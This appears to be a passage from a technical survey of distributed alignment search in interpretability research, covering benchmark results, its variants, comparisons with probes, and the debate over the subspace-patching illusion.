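The left-relation subspace might still have encoded the two objects themselves rather than whether they matched. To test this, the researchers kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace to look for a smaller part that held the first object's identity. The part they found had an IIA of 51 per cent. The network seems to have already computed the relation and to represent it in a form that can't be separated into the two objects. This rules out only a linear separation, since a rotation can't find any other kind.

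These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. Reusing the training pairs matters little here, because a 16-by-16 matrix is too small to memorise 640,000 of them.

DAS might be able to produce such scores even from a network that computes nothing useful. To test this, Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because wider layers have more random structure to exploit. These results support the finding for 16 units but are less reassuring about very wide layers.

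### One relation or two words

The second task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In each example, the two sentences differ by one word, and one of these words is more general. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the pattern. "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "The people are not playing instruments", although sitars are instruments.

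The high-level causal model has two yes-or-no variables. One records lexical entailment, which is whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". The other records whether the sentences contain a negation, in which case the algorithm reverses the answer.

Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly, then searched the activation at the special first token, which BERT uses to classify the pair. In layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions assigned to each variable, IIA was 100 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the best assignment of whole neurons. On IIA alone, this result looks as good as the one for equality.

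A second rotation split the lexical entailment subspace and found a part that held the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. The subspace was, in the paper's phrase, a "data structure" that contained two word identities, although it had looked like a representation of the relation between the words.

The first search couldn't have revealed this. Suppose the base words are "taxi" and "car", and the source words are "instruments" and "sitars". If the subspace holds a yes-or-no verdict, swapping it changes "yes" to "no". If it holds both words, swapping it replaces "taxi" and "car" with "instruments" and "sitars", and later layers then compute that the first doesn't entail the second. The output is the same either way, so we can distinguish the two possibilities only by swapping half of the subspace. If it holds both words, we can replace "taxi" with "instruments" and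 leave "car" in place, and the network will output whether "instruments" entails "car".

The other toy network from the first section has the same property. Its hidden state is (a, ab), and its output is the product of the two coordinates, which is b. Swapping either coordinate alone gives the predicted b only half the time. Swapping both always works, so a two-dimensional search for b reaches 100 per cent. But the hidden state holds only the two factors, which the network multiplies afterwards to get b.

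This does not make the high-level causal model false. *Causal Abstraction* allows an alignment to merge many states of the network into one value of a variable, so every pair of words in which the first entails the second can count as "yes". But then the alignment turns the two words into a relation, and the network may not have done so by layer 9. A perfect IIA shows that the contents of a subspace are enough to determine the variable's value for the rest of the computation, but not that the network has already computed that value.

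In the original scores, an algorithm that stored only the identity of one word already reached 96 per cent in layer 9, close to the 100 per cent for the relation. In the equality network, the corresponding figures were 52 and 100. When an algorithm that stores the inputs scores nearly as well as one that stores the result, that is a reason to examine what the subspace contains. The perfect BERT score was also measured on training pairs. Held-out results matter more here because the search fitted a 768-by-768 matrix, with nearly 590,000 entries, to 24,000 examples. Later studies such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measure IIA on held-out swaps.

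### What the user has to choose

DAS automates the search for a rotation, but the user still has to supply the algorithm, the place to search, the size of the subspace and the input pairs. A poor choice of any of these can produce a misleading score.

DAS can test only the algorithms that someone has thought of, and a perfect score for one isn't evidence against an untested one, because several may fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms for it by matching sets of neurons to each intermediate variable, and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. Searching rotated subspaces too could only have added to the total, since a set of neurons is a special case of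 a subspace. In their experiments with networks of different widths, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect alignment. These were toy networks, and fewer explanations fit when a network had to learn several tasks at once (up to four), so fewer may fit a language model.

An algorithm can also be too coarse. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or r", then used DAS to search for the final answer as a single variable. One early site tracked only r, but its IIA was about 78 per cent, so it could be mistaken for a noisy copy of the answer. If p, q and r are independent and each true half the time, swapping r alone should produce, in about 81 per cent of cases, the output predicted for swapping the full answer.

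Li and colleagues discovered this by grouping inputs that could successfully exchange activations. In one group, "p and q" was always false, so the answer was simply r. They then added "p and q" to the algorithm as its own variable, repeated the analysis, and recovered the whole formula. The same approach also showed where a hypothesis about a language model failed. The model had to recall one of ten groups of facts from its prompt, and the hypothesis was that it keeps track of the group's position. This worked for the first three groups and the last but failed for the six in between, a difference that a single IIA would average over.

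The choice of where to search matters because a variable may be present at only a few layers. In the equality network, a search confined to layer 2 would have missed the relations almost entirely. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues searched a single token position, since a full rotation across all positions would have needed about 15 billion parameters. Such a search can miss a variable that the network stores elsewhere or spreads over several positions. *MIB* tests a few hand-picked positions at every layer and reports both the best layer and the average, which at least shows when success depends on one favourable layer.

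If the subspace is too small, the variable may not fit. In the 16-unit equality network, IIA for both relations rose from 88 per cent with one dimension per relation to 97 with two and 100 with eight. But at eight, the two subspaces fill the layer, so the perfect score doesn't show how much of that space the relations need. A large subspace may also include other information. This is a possibility in BERT, where the smallest subspace tested had 64 dimensions, though a yes-or-no verdict could fit in one. Researchers usually repeat the search with several sizes, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the size as well.

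Finally, the input pairs determine which explanations the test can distinguish. *MIB* includes multiple-choice questions, for which its algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is the second choice, labelled B, in the base input and the first choice, labelled K, in the source input. Swapping in the source's position should produce A, the label of the base's first choice, while swapping in the source's letter should produce K. If both questions used the labels A and B, either swap should produce A, so the pair couldn't distinguish the two variables. Pairs for which the swap should leave the output unchanged help to detect swaps that disturb too much, but as in the AND network, too many of them reward a swap that does nothing.

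*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows how much harder the test can be with well-designed pairs. It used the version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace to search for the carry in four-digit addition, at four layers and two positions in two checkpoints of a model. In every pair, the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer, so leaving the answer unchanged scores zero. On 64 held-out pairs, the best intervention succeeded once in one checkpoint (1.6 per cent) and eight times in the other (12.5 per cent), even though the learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions.

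Such a low score is hard to interpret. The model may add without a separate carry variable, or it may keep one somewhere the search didn't cover. With only 1,024 training pairs, the search may also have missed a good subspace. *MIB* also got weak results for the carry, and suggests that its models either have no such variable or encode it nonlinearly, in which case no rotation can isolate it.

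## Variants of the search and how they score

Later variants of DAS automate some of the choices that basic DAS leaves to the user. Boundless DAS learns the size of the subspace, and HyperDAS uses a second network to pick the token positions and the subspace. Multi-task DAS adds training pairs in which a swap should not change the answer. DAS and its variants usually outscore probes and other methods on benchmarks, but these benchmarks measure the same effect that DAS training maximises.

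### Learning the size of the subspace

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it can't learn a whole number like k directly. For an activation with 1,024 numbers, a full search would take 1,024 runs of DAS, one for each size. *Interpretability at Scale* avoids this by giving each variable a block of rotated coordinates with movable edges. Coordinate i gets the weight

Mᵢ = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β),

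where l and u are the lower and upper edges, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets how blurred the edges are. The patched activation is

b* = Rᵀ[(1 − M) ∘ Rb + M ∘ Rs],

where ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. With edges at 0 and 100 and β = 2, coordinate 96 gets a weight of 0.88, coordinate 100 gets 0.5 and coordinate 104 gets 0.12. Moving an edge slightly changes these weights slightly, so gradient descent can learn where the edge should be. β shrinks during training, and for the final test every weight becomes 0 or 1, which makes the swap an ordinary subspace swap.

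The paper tried this on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. The paper tested four algorithms that would solve the task:

| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
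| whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| the same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| the midpoint between the bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| the pair of bounds | 72% | about 60% |

These hypotheses can predict different outputs for the same prompts. Suppose both prompts have bounds of 1.30 and 8.55, and the price is 0.50 in the base and 9.50 in the source, so both answers are "No". If we copy only the value of "above the lower bound" from the source, the base price passes both checks, and the first algorithm predicts "Yes". Copying a subspace that held the price itself, or the final answer, would still give "No".

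The scores are the highest across all the layers and positions searched, from the best of three runs, so they are somewhat inflated. The tests on new kinds of prompt are more convincing. A search trained on bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 reached an IIA of 94 per cent on those bounds and 95 per cent on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. A price of 4.00 is too low for the first pair but not for the second, so a subspace that recorded only whether the price exceeded 5.49 would have done worse on the new bounds. For the algorithm with both checks, IIA fell only from 86 to 83 per cent when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and by the same amount when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". With the new answer words, the score dropped mainly in the last few layers at the final token, where Alpaca had probably begun to turn the result into a particular word.

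*Interpretability at Scale* also ran the search on the first layer of an untrained network with the same architecture. IIA reached 69 per cent at some positions, about the same as the 66 per cent that always giving the most common answer would score. It fell to zero on every test with changed prompts, and on a second untrained network. Alpaca's alignment is clearly different from these results, but each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the space. That is roughly 200 to 400 dimensions for a yes-or-no fact, so the subspaces may well have contained other information.

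### Changing one attribute and sparing the rest

If we are looking for the subspace that encodes a city's continent and all our prompts ask about continents, swapping everything the model represents about the city would give a perfect score, even though it would also change the country and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that penalises changes to these other attributes. In one example, the base prompt asks for Albert Einstein's field of study and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. Swapping the subspace for field of study should change the answer from physics to chemistry, while swapping the one for birth year should leave the answer unchanged.

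The benchmark's Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as intended, and its Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 100, which gives it a Disentangle score of 50, so a useful method should score above 50.

Huang and colleagues also introduced multi-task DAS, which trains on both kinds of pair. The correct answer after the swap is the source's value if the prompt asks about the targeted attribute, and the base's value if it asks about anything else. Multi-task DAS scored best in their comparison on the language model Llama2-7B.

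### Choosing the site with a second network

Multi-task DAS still needs someone to choose the token position, usually the last token of the entity's name. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second transformer to make this choice. For the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", it works as follows:

1. The second network reads a description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", along with the activations of the model under study on both prompts.
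2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It outputs a vector v, which turns a learned set of perpendicular directions R′ into R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv). The part in brackets is a reflection, so the directions stay perpendicular.
4. The swap copies that subspace from "Paris" to "nna", and the model should answer "France".

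The user still chooses the layer. At the best layer between 10 and 15 of Llama3-8B, HyperDAS had an average Disentangle score of 84.7 over five types of entity, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. Most of the gain came from cities and verbs. HyperDAS didn't improve the Cause score for Nobel laureates (55.4, compared with 56.0) or occupations (50.4, compared with 50.7). Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training multi-task DAS.

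Sun and colleagues worried that a search this powerful might "hack" the benchmark, so they blocked several ways to do it. The second network could have learned to intervene only when the prompt asked about the targeted attribute, which would get a perfect score without finding any subspace. They hid the part of the base prompt that asks about an attribute from the network to prevent this. The network could also blend activations from many tokens during training. They added a penalty for blending, but when the penalty was too strong, the search learned to blend all of the tokens. It then scored about 94 with blended activations but failed completely when each base token could receive only one source token.

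Even with these precautions, the best version usually read a city's attributes from the last token of its name in the source prompt but wrote them to the second-last token in the base prompt. This is odd because, if a model stores a fact in one place, reading and writing should happen in the same place. A version required to read and write in the same place did slightly better on cities but much worse on verbs, and its average fell to 76.9, about the same as multi-task DAS. When Sun and colleagues trained that version on all five entity types together, it scored 54.8, with Cause scores between 2 and 22, so it had mostly learned to leave the model's output unchanged.

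### DAS against probes

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS directly with probes on 29 tasks about English syntax, using the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same data. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

Every method had to supply a single direction, and the test swapped the activation along it. For the probe, this was its weight vector. Difference-in-means used the line between the average activations of the two classes. Each method learned from 400 pairs and was tested on 100 others. The score for a swap that should change "is" to "are" is

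log(odds of "are" over "is" after the swap) − log(the same odds before it).

The benchmark score is the effect at the most effective position in each layer, averaged over layers. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS averaged 9.95, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 21,000. The probe averaged 3.42 (a factor of about 31), difference-in-means 2.91, and a random direction 0.01. So the probe's direction affected the output, but far less than the direction DAS learned.

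Arora and colleagues then adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In a task where the model should say "he" or "she", they replaced these answers with "dog" and "give", and asked each method to produce the new words instead. No mechanism in the model should link a person's gender to these words. Selectivity is again the real score minus the control score:

| Model size (parameters) | DAS, real task | Probe, real task | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
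|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

(The probe's selectivity can exceed its original score because swaps along its direction sometimes move the control words the wrong way.)

DAS loses its lead at 160 million parameters and does not regain it in larger models. In the largest model, its selectivity is a quarter of its original score. DAS could evidently push the model towards "dog" and "give" quite well, and it also found effects in a newly initialised Pythia model. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training.

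The two methods agreed more closely on where information was. For sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any" because of the "No", they largely agreed on which words carried the negation at each layer of the 1-billion-parameter model. The negation information passed from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb "has", and then to the main verb. DAS may therefore be more reliable for locating information than its inflated effect sizes suggest.

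### DAS against neurons and sparse autoencoders

*MIB* compares DAS with methods that choose from a fixed set of features. These features are raw neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. For each set, *MIB* learns a mask that selects the features to swap, using the same high-level causal model that supervises DAS. It also tests swapping the whole activation.

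These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B. The first number is the average IIA over layers and the second is the IIA at the best layer:

| Method | Position of the right choice, colour questions | Position of the right choice, science questions | A city's continent | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 / 91 | 74 / 84 | 75 / 83 | 54 / 65 |
| neurons | 66 / 73 | 69 / 82 | 68 / 80 | 47 / 58 |
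| principal components | 53 / 74 | 72 / 83 | 62 / 74 | 37 / 56 |
| sparse autoencoder | 58 / 65 | 55 / 67 | 64 / 72 | 38 / 55 |
| whole activation | 46 / 68 | 47 / 72 | 53 / 62 | 35 / 45 |

DAS led in each of these columns, and its margin at the best layer ranged from 1 point for science questions to 17 for colour questions. For the carry in the smaller model, Gemma-2, masked neurons did better than DAS (43 per cent against 35), though all methods were near chance. In the Mary and John task, *MIB* searched the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads for the position and name signals, and measured the squared error in the predicted logit difference. DAS was clearly better for the name (2.08 against 2.35 for neurons) but barely better for the position (2.20 against 2.22).

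The result for sparse autoencoders is easier to interpret than DAS's lead, because neurons and autoencoder features received the same supervision through the same kind of mask. Neurons usually did better. The comparison covered only publicly available autoencoders and a few variables that researchers had specified in advance. Autoencoders might still help discover variables that nobody thought to test.

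More flexible versions of DAS have since scored higher on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition in which one team entered two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. One used a small MLP, and the other only applied the tanh function to the features. On Llama-3.1, the tanh method raised average IIA from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. The MLP method did about as well. The tanh method did not help with the carry, where it scored 53 against 54 for DAS, and the team submitted no MLP result for that task.

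The reason the scores improved is unclear. The MLP was active only during training, so it may have helped the search find a better subspace rather than revealing a non-linear representation. Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive map can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. The organisers kept the leaderboard open after the competition.

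### How fair the contest is

All of these benchmarks reward a method for changing the output in the predicted way. DAS is trained to do exactly that, unlike a probe. *MIB* therefore calls DAS's lead unsurprising and treats the DAS score as a reference point for methods that learn features without supervision. *CausalGym* has a further bias because its score has no upper limit. A direction that exactly reproduces the source sentence's effect scores lower than one that makes the model even more confident of "are".

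Testing on held-out inputs prevents a method from scoring well by memorising its training pairs. The more the new inputs differ from those pairs, the better they test whether the result generalises. *CausalGym* builds its training and test sentences from the same templates, while *MIB*'s private test set for the Mary and John task uses names that don't occur in training. The Alpaca study went further by changing the bounds and the answer words.

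But a subspace can work on every held-out input and still include directions that the model doesn't use, as the direction halfway between the axes did in the two-coordinate network.

Control tasks test for a different problem, that the search could have produced a high score for any answers at all. They measure how much freedom the method has, but not how it used that freedom on the real task. DAS learns a separate direction for "dog" and "give", so success there doesn't show that its direction for "he" and "she" is spurious, and failure wouldn't show that it is genuine. Subtracting the control score from the real-task score is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it doesn't divide the original effect into real and artificial parts.

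A better check is to test predictions that DAS was not trained to satisfy. If a subspace really holds an intermediate result, researchers should be able to use that result in a different task and find the parts of the network that compute it.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran several checks of this kind in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, and do the same with the days of the week, so one might expect the model to rotate six steps around the circle instead.

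The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of the time when the sum went past December. Rotation around a circle should make both cases equally easy, so these mistakes suggest that the model may not be using it.

They used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They repeated the search separately for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, training on 3,584 pairs and testing on 512 others. All the pairs came from prompts that the model answered correctly. These are the test scores at layer 18, with the two inputs measured just before the layer's MLP and the answer just after it:

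| Task | Starting value | Amount added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs into an answer. In ordinary addition, DAS could not separate the two inputs well even before the MLP. Probes found no circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had appeared.

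To test whether the model represents the answer as a number, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. They combined the answer subspaces for months and addition, then copied the contents of the combined subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never made a month more likely.

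In the second result, the swap produced different numbers for three and fifteen, although both correspond to March, so the model still had the sum and not just the month. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, the swap revealed the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had often computed 30 but failed to convert it to a month. DAS had never trained on a swap between months and numbers, so its training objective doesn't explain these results.

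The model appears to encode the sum n as a set of positions on circles with different periods. For each period T, it represents

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T).

The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 numbers rather than months or weekdays. With a period of 2, the position shows whether the sum is odd or even, and with a period of 10, it shows the last digit. The researchers trained linear probes to find these positions in ordinary addition, then used the probes' directions to change the answers to the other tasks. This worked on average, but they had to make the signal ten times its normal size, and it largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". These directions are probably only part of what later layers use.

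Finally, they looked for the neurons that do the adding. Each neuron in an MLP writes to the residual stream along a fixed vector, so they calculated what fraction of that vector's length lay in the DAS subspace for the answer. In the addition task, 28 neurons in layer 18 exceeded a threshold of 0.4, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP. Apart from one neuron for hours, every neuron that passed the threshold in another task was among these 28. Setting them to zero had a large effect:

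| Task | Normal accuracy | These 28 set to zero | All others in the MLP set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The neurons with period 5 jointly write a vector that points to 2 on a circle of five, because 22 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Those with period 10 point to 2 on a circle of ten. Several periods together give a sharper answer than one long period. When the researchers disabled only the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to the neighbouring answers.

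DAS picked out these neurons, but the evidence for their role comes from removing them, a test that doesn't depend on the DAS score. They also mattered for differently worded questions, although the model was much less accurate on some of those even before the neurons were removed.

Weekdays fit the account less well. Copying weekday sums into addition prompts produced numbers that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which implies a different numbering. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they don't establish how later layers turn 14 into February.

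## The subspace-patching illusion and the reply to it

In the two-coordinate network from the first section, swapping along the direction halfway between the axes always gave the right output, although only half of that direction lay along the coordinate that carried the variable, and the network ignores the other coordinate. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a swap can succeed even when the only part of the direction that affects the output doesn't carry the variable. That part may have the same value on every ordinary input, so the network can't be using it to carry anything. They called this an interpretability illusion. DAS appears to have located a variable, but the swap itself has connected the variable to the output.

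In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accepted much of the mathematics but rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS. Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, also co-wrote the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

### A route through a dormant direction

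A swap along a direction can change the answer only if two conditions hold. The base and source activations must differ along the direction, or there is nothing to copy, and moving the activation along it must affect the output. A direction that the network really uses meets both conditions. But a direction can also meet them by combining two others that each meet only one:

- A causally disconnected direction has no effect on the output, whatever value it takes. It may still vary with the feature under study.
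- A dormant direction hardly varies on natural inputs, so swapping it does nothing, but the output would change if something moved it far enough.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit, h₁, varies with x but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output. Only h₃ both varies with x and affects the output. If we replace h₃ with its value on a source input x′, the state becomes (x, 0, x′) and the output is x′, as it should be.

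Now take the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions, scaled to length 1, which is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source and base states differ by (x′ − x)(1, 0, 1). The component of this difference along v is (x′ − x)/√2, and all of it comes from h₁. The swap adds that much of v to the base state:

(x, 0, x) + ((x′ − x)/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).

The output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, the same as swapping h₃ gives. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. But h₃ still holds the old input, and h₂ is 2, a value no input could give it.

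Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. Neither does swapping both together, because this copies the source's actual value of h₂, which is 0. The swap changes the output only along a direction that combines the two units, so that a difference in h₁ changes h₂.

If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the swap picks up a fraction cos α of the difference between the inputs and transfers a fraction sin α of that to the dormant direction. The product cos α sin α is largest at 45 degrees, so an equal mix of the two directions changes the output most. A search that rewards changes in the output can therefore favor such mixtures.

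### Testing a direction by splitting it

To test whether a learned direction works this way, Makelov and colleagues split it into two parts. One part lies in the null space of a weight matrix, which contains the directions that the matrix maps to zero. The other lies in the row space, which is orthogonal to the null space and affects the matrix's output. They remove the null-space part and swap along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the original swap depended on differences that the matrix maps to zero.

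Wu and colleagues objected that this test rejects good directions too, and they used the toy network to show it. Only the output weights (0, 2, 1) read the hidden state, so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃, which Makelov and colleagues themselves consider faithful, splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8),

where (0, 0.4, 0.2) lies in the row space and (0, −0.4, 0.8) in the null space. Let r be the row-space part. The swap adds ((s − b)·r)r to the base state, which gives only 20 per cent of the original effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

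This arithmetic is right, but the same calculation gives 40 per cent for the illusory direction, so the illusory direction does better than the faithful one on this version of the test. Both figures depend on the length of r. The swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, but r is shorter. The formula uses r twice, first to measure the difference along r and then to change the state along r, so the effect is multiplied by the square of r's length. That square is 0.2 for the faithful direction and 0.4 for the illusory one.

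Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts to length 1, and they say that this would make the faithful direction look even more illusory. In fact, rescaling removes the problem:

| Direction | Output after the full swap | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithful, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

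After rescaling, both directions have the same row-space part, (0, 2, 1)/√5, because a network with one output has a one-dimensional row space. Swapping along that line transfers everything that affects the output. Both directions therefore pass the rescaled test, so it can't distinguish them. The toy network shows neither that the test, as Makelov and colleagues ran it, rejects faithful directions nor that it works. An MLP layer has hundreds of outputs, so the row-space parts of two directions can differ and the test can be informative.

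Wu and colleagues also argue more generally, without relying on the footnote, that a direction a network uses will normally overlap somewhat with the null space of the next layer. Inputs to the toy network move the hidden state along (1, 0, 1), and a direction like this need not be orthogonal to that null space.

The toy network also allows more than one description. Wu and colleagues rotate the hidden layer so that v becomes one of the axes. The three new coordinates then contribute x, −x and x to the output, so v carries a genuine copy of the input that another coordinate cancels, and h₃ carries a second copy. Makelov and colleagues found a different rotation in which only v carries the signal, and the direction of h₃ becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They concede that the labels are artificial in this example. In a transformer, however, such a rotation would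 have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream. They argue against this mixing because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs, so explanations that keep them separate should be simpler.

### Layer 8 of GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on the Mary and John task. They used DAS to find two directions for the position signal, one in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream just after layer 8. The MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads that write this signal and the Name Mover Heads that read it. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not occur in training.

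| What they swapped | Fractional logit difference decrease | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

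Swapping the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident of the right name, but swapping it along just one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the null-space part of the direction is removed. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix expected from the toy network. If the logits respond roughly in proportion to the size of the swap, these figures imply that about five sixths of the activation difference along the direction came from components that don't affect the MLP's output.

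Other measurements are consistent with this. The null-space part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part does. On ordinary sentences, the MLP writes little about name order to the direction that the Name Mover Heads read, but after the swap it writes a strong signal there, with the opposite sign.

The direction in the residual stream passes the same test. No direction at that point is in the null space of every later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the queries of the three Name Mover Heads as a stand-in for the components that read the position. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect these queries lowered the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. They also calculated, without DAS, which direction most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78,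 where 1 would mean identical and two random directions would score about 0.03. They then checked which components write to the learned direction on ordinary sentences, and only the output of the S-Inhibition Heads differed between the two name orders. So some components of the intact network write to the residual-stream direction and others read from it, and neither finding relies on the success of the swap.

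To test whether the MLP encodes the position in many dimensions, so that a single direction gives a distorted view of it, Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 dimensions. This gave a decrease of 62 per cent and flipped 13 per cent of answers. They then split each of the 100 directions into its null-space and row-space parts and swapped all 200. This larger subspace contains the original one, but swapping it gave a decrease of only 17 per cent and flipped only 2 per cent of answers. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together fails in the toy network for the same reason. In the residual stream, a similar enlargement only changed the decrease from 190 to 200 per cent.

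The strongest evidence came from an experiment with a random-weight MLP, scaled so that its output was as large as the real MLP's. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the random MLP's hidden activation and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the direction from the real MLP had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the swap's success must come from the MLP's position in the network and from the search for a direction.

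### Is 4 per cent a finding?

Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment and got similar results, with about 70 per cent of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. But they interpreted the 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. In the Alpaca study, accuracy was around 85 per cent even on changed prompts. By that standard, 4 per cent would not support a claim to have found a position variable in the MLP.

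They also criticise the fractional logit difference decrease. If a model gives Mary a probability of 0.505 and John 0.495, a swap that lowers Mary's probability to 0.5025 scores about 50 per cent, although the model behaves almost as before. This can happen when the two names are nearly tied, but on the test sentences GPT-2 Small typically favours the right name by odds of about 27 to 1. A decrease of 46.7 per cent lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change for one component at one position.

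Counting how often patching flips the answer would have prevented a false claim here, but mainly because a single MLP has too little effect to flip the answer by itself. Ranking components by logit difference would have put this MLP near the top.

The reply also objects that comparing how activations vary along the two parts can't establish a causal claim, because activations along a direction can vary strongly with a concept even if that direction has little effect on the output. This is a fair criticism of those comparisons, but it doesn't apply to the swaps of the separate parts or to the random-weight experiment, which are interventions. The reply doesn't discuss the random-weight experiment.

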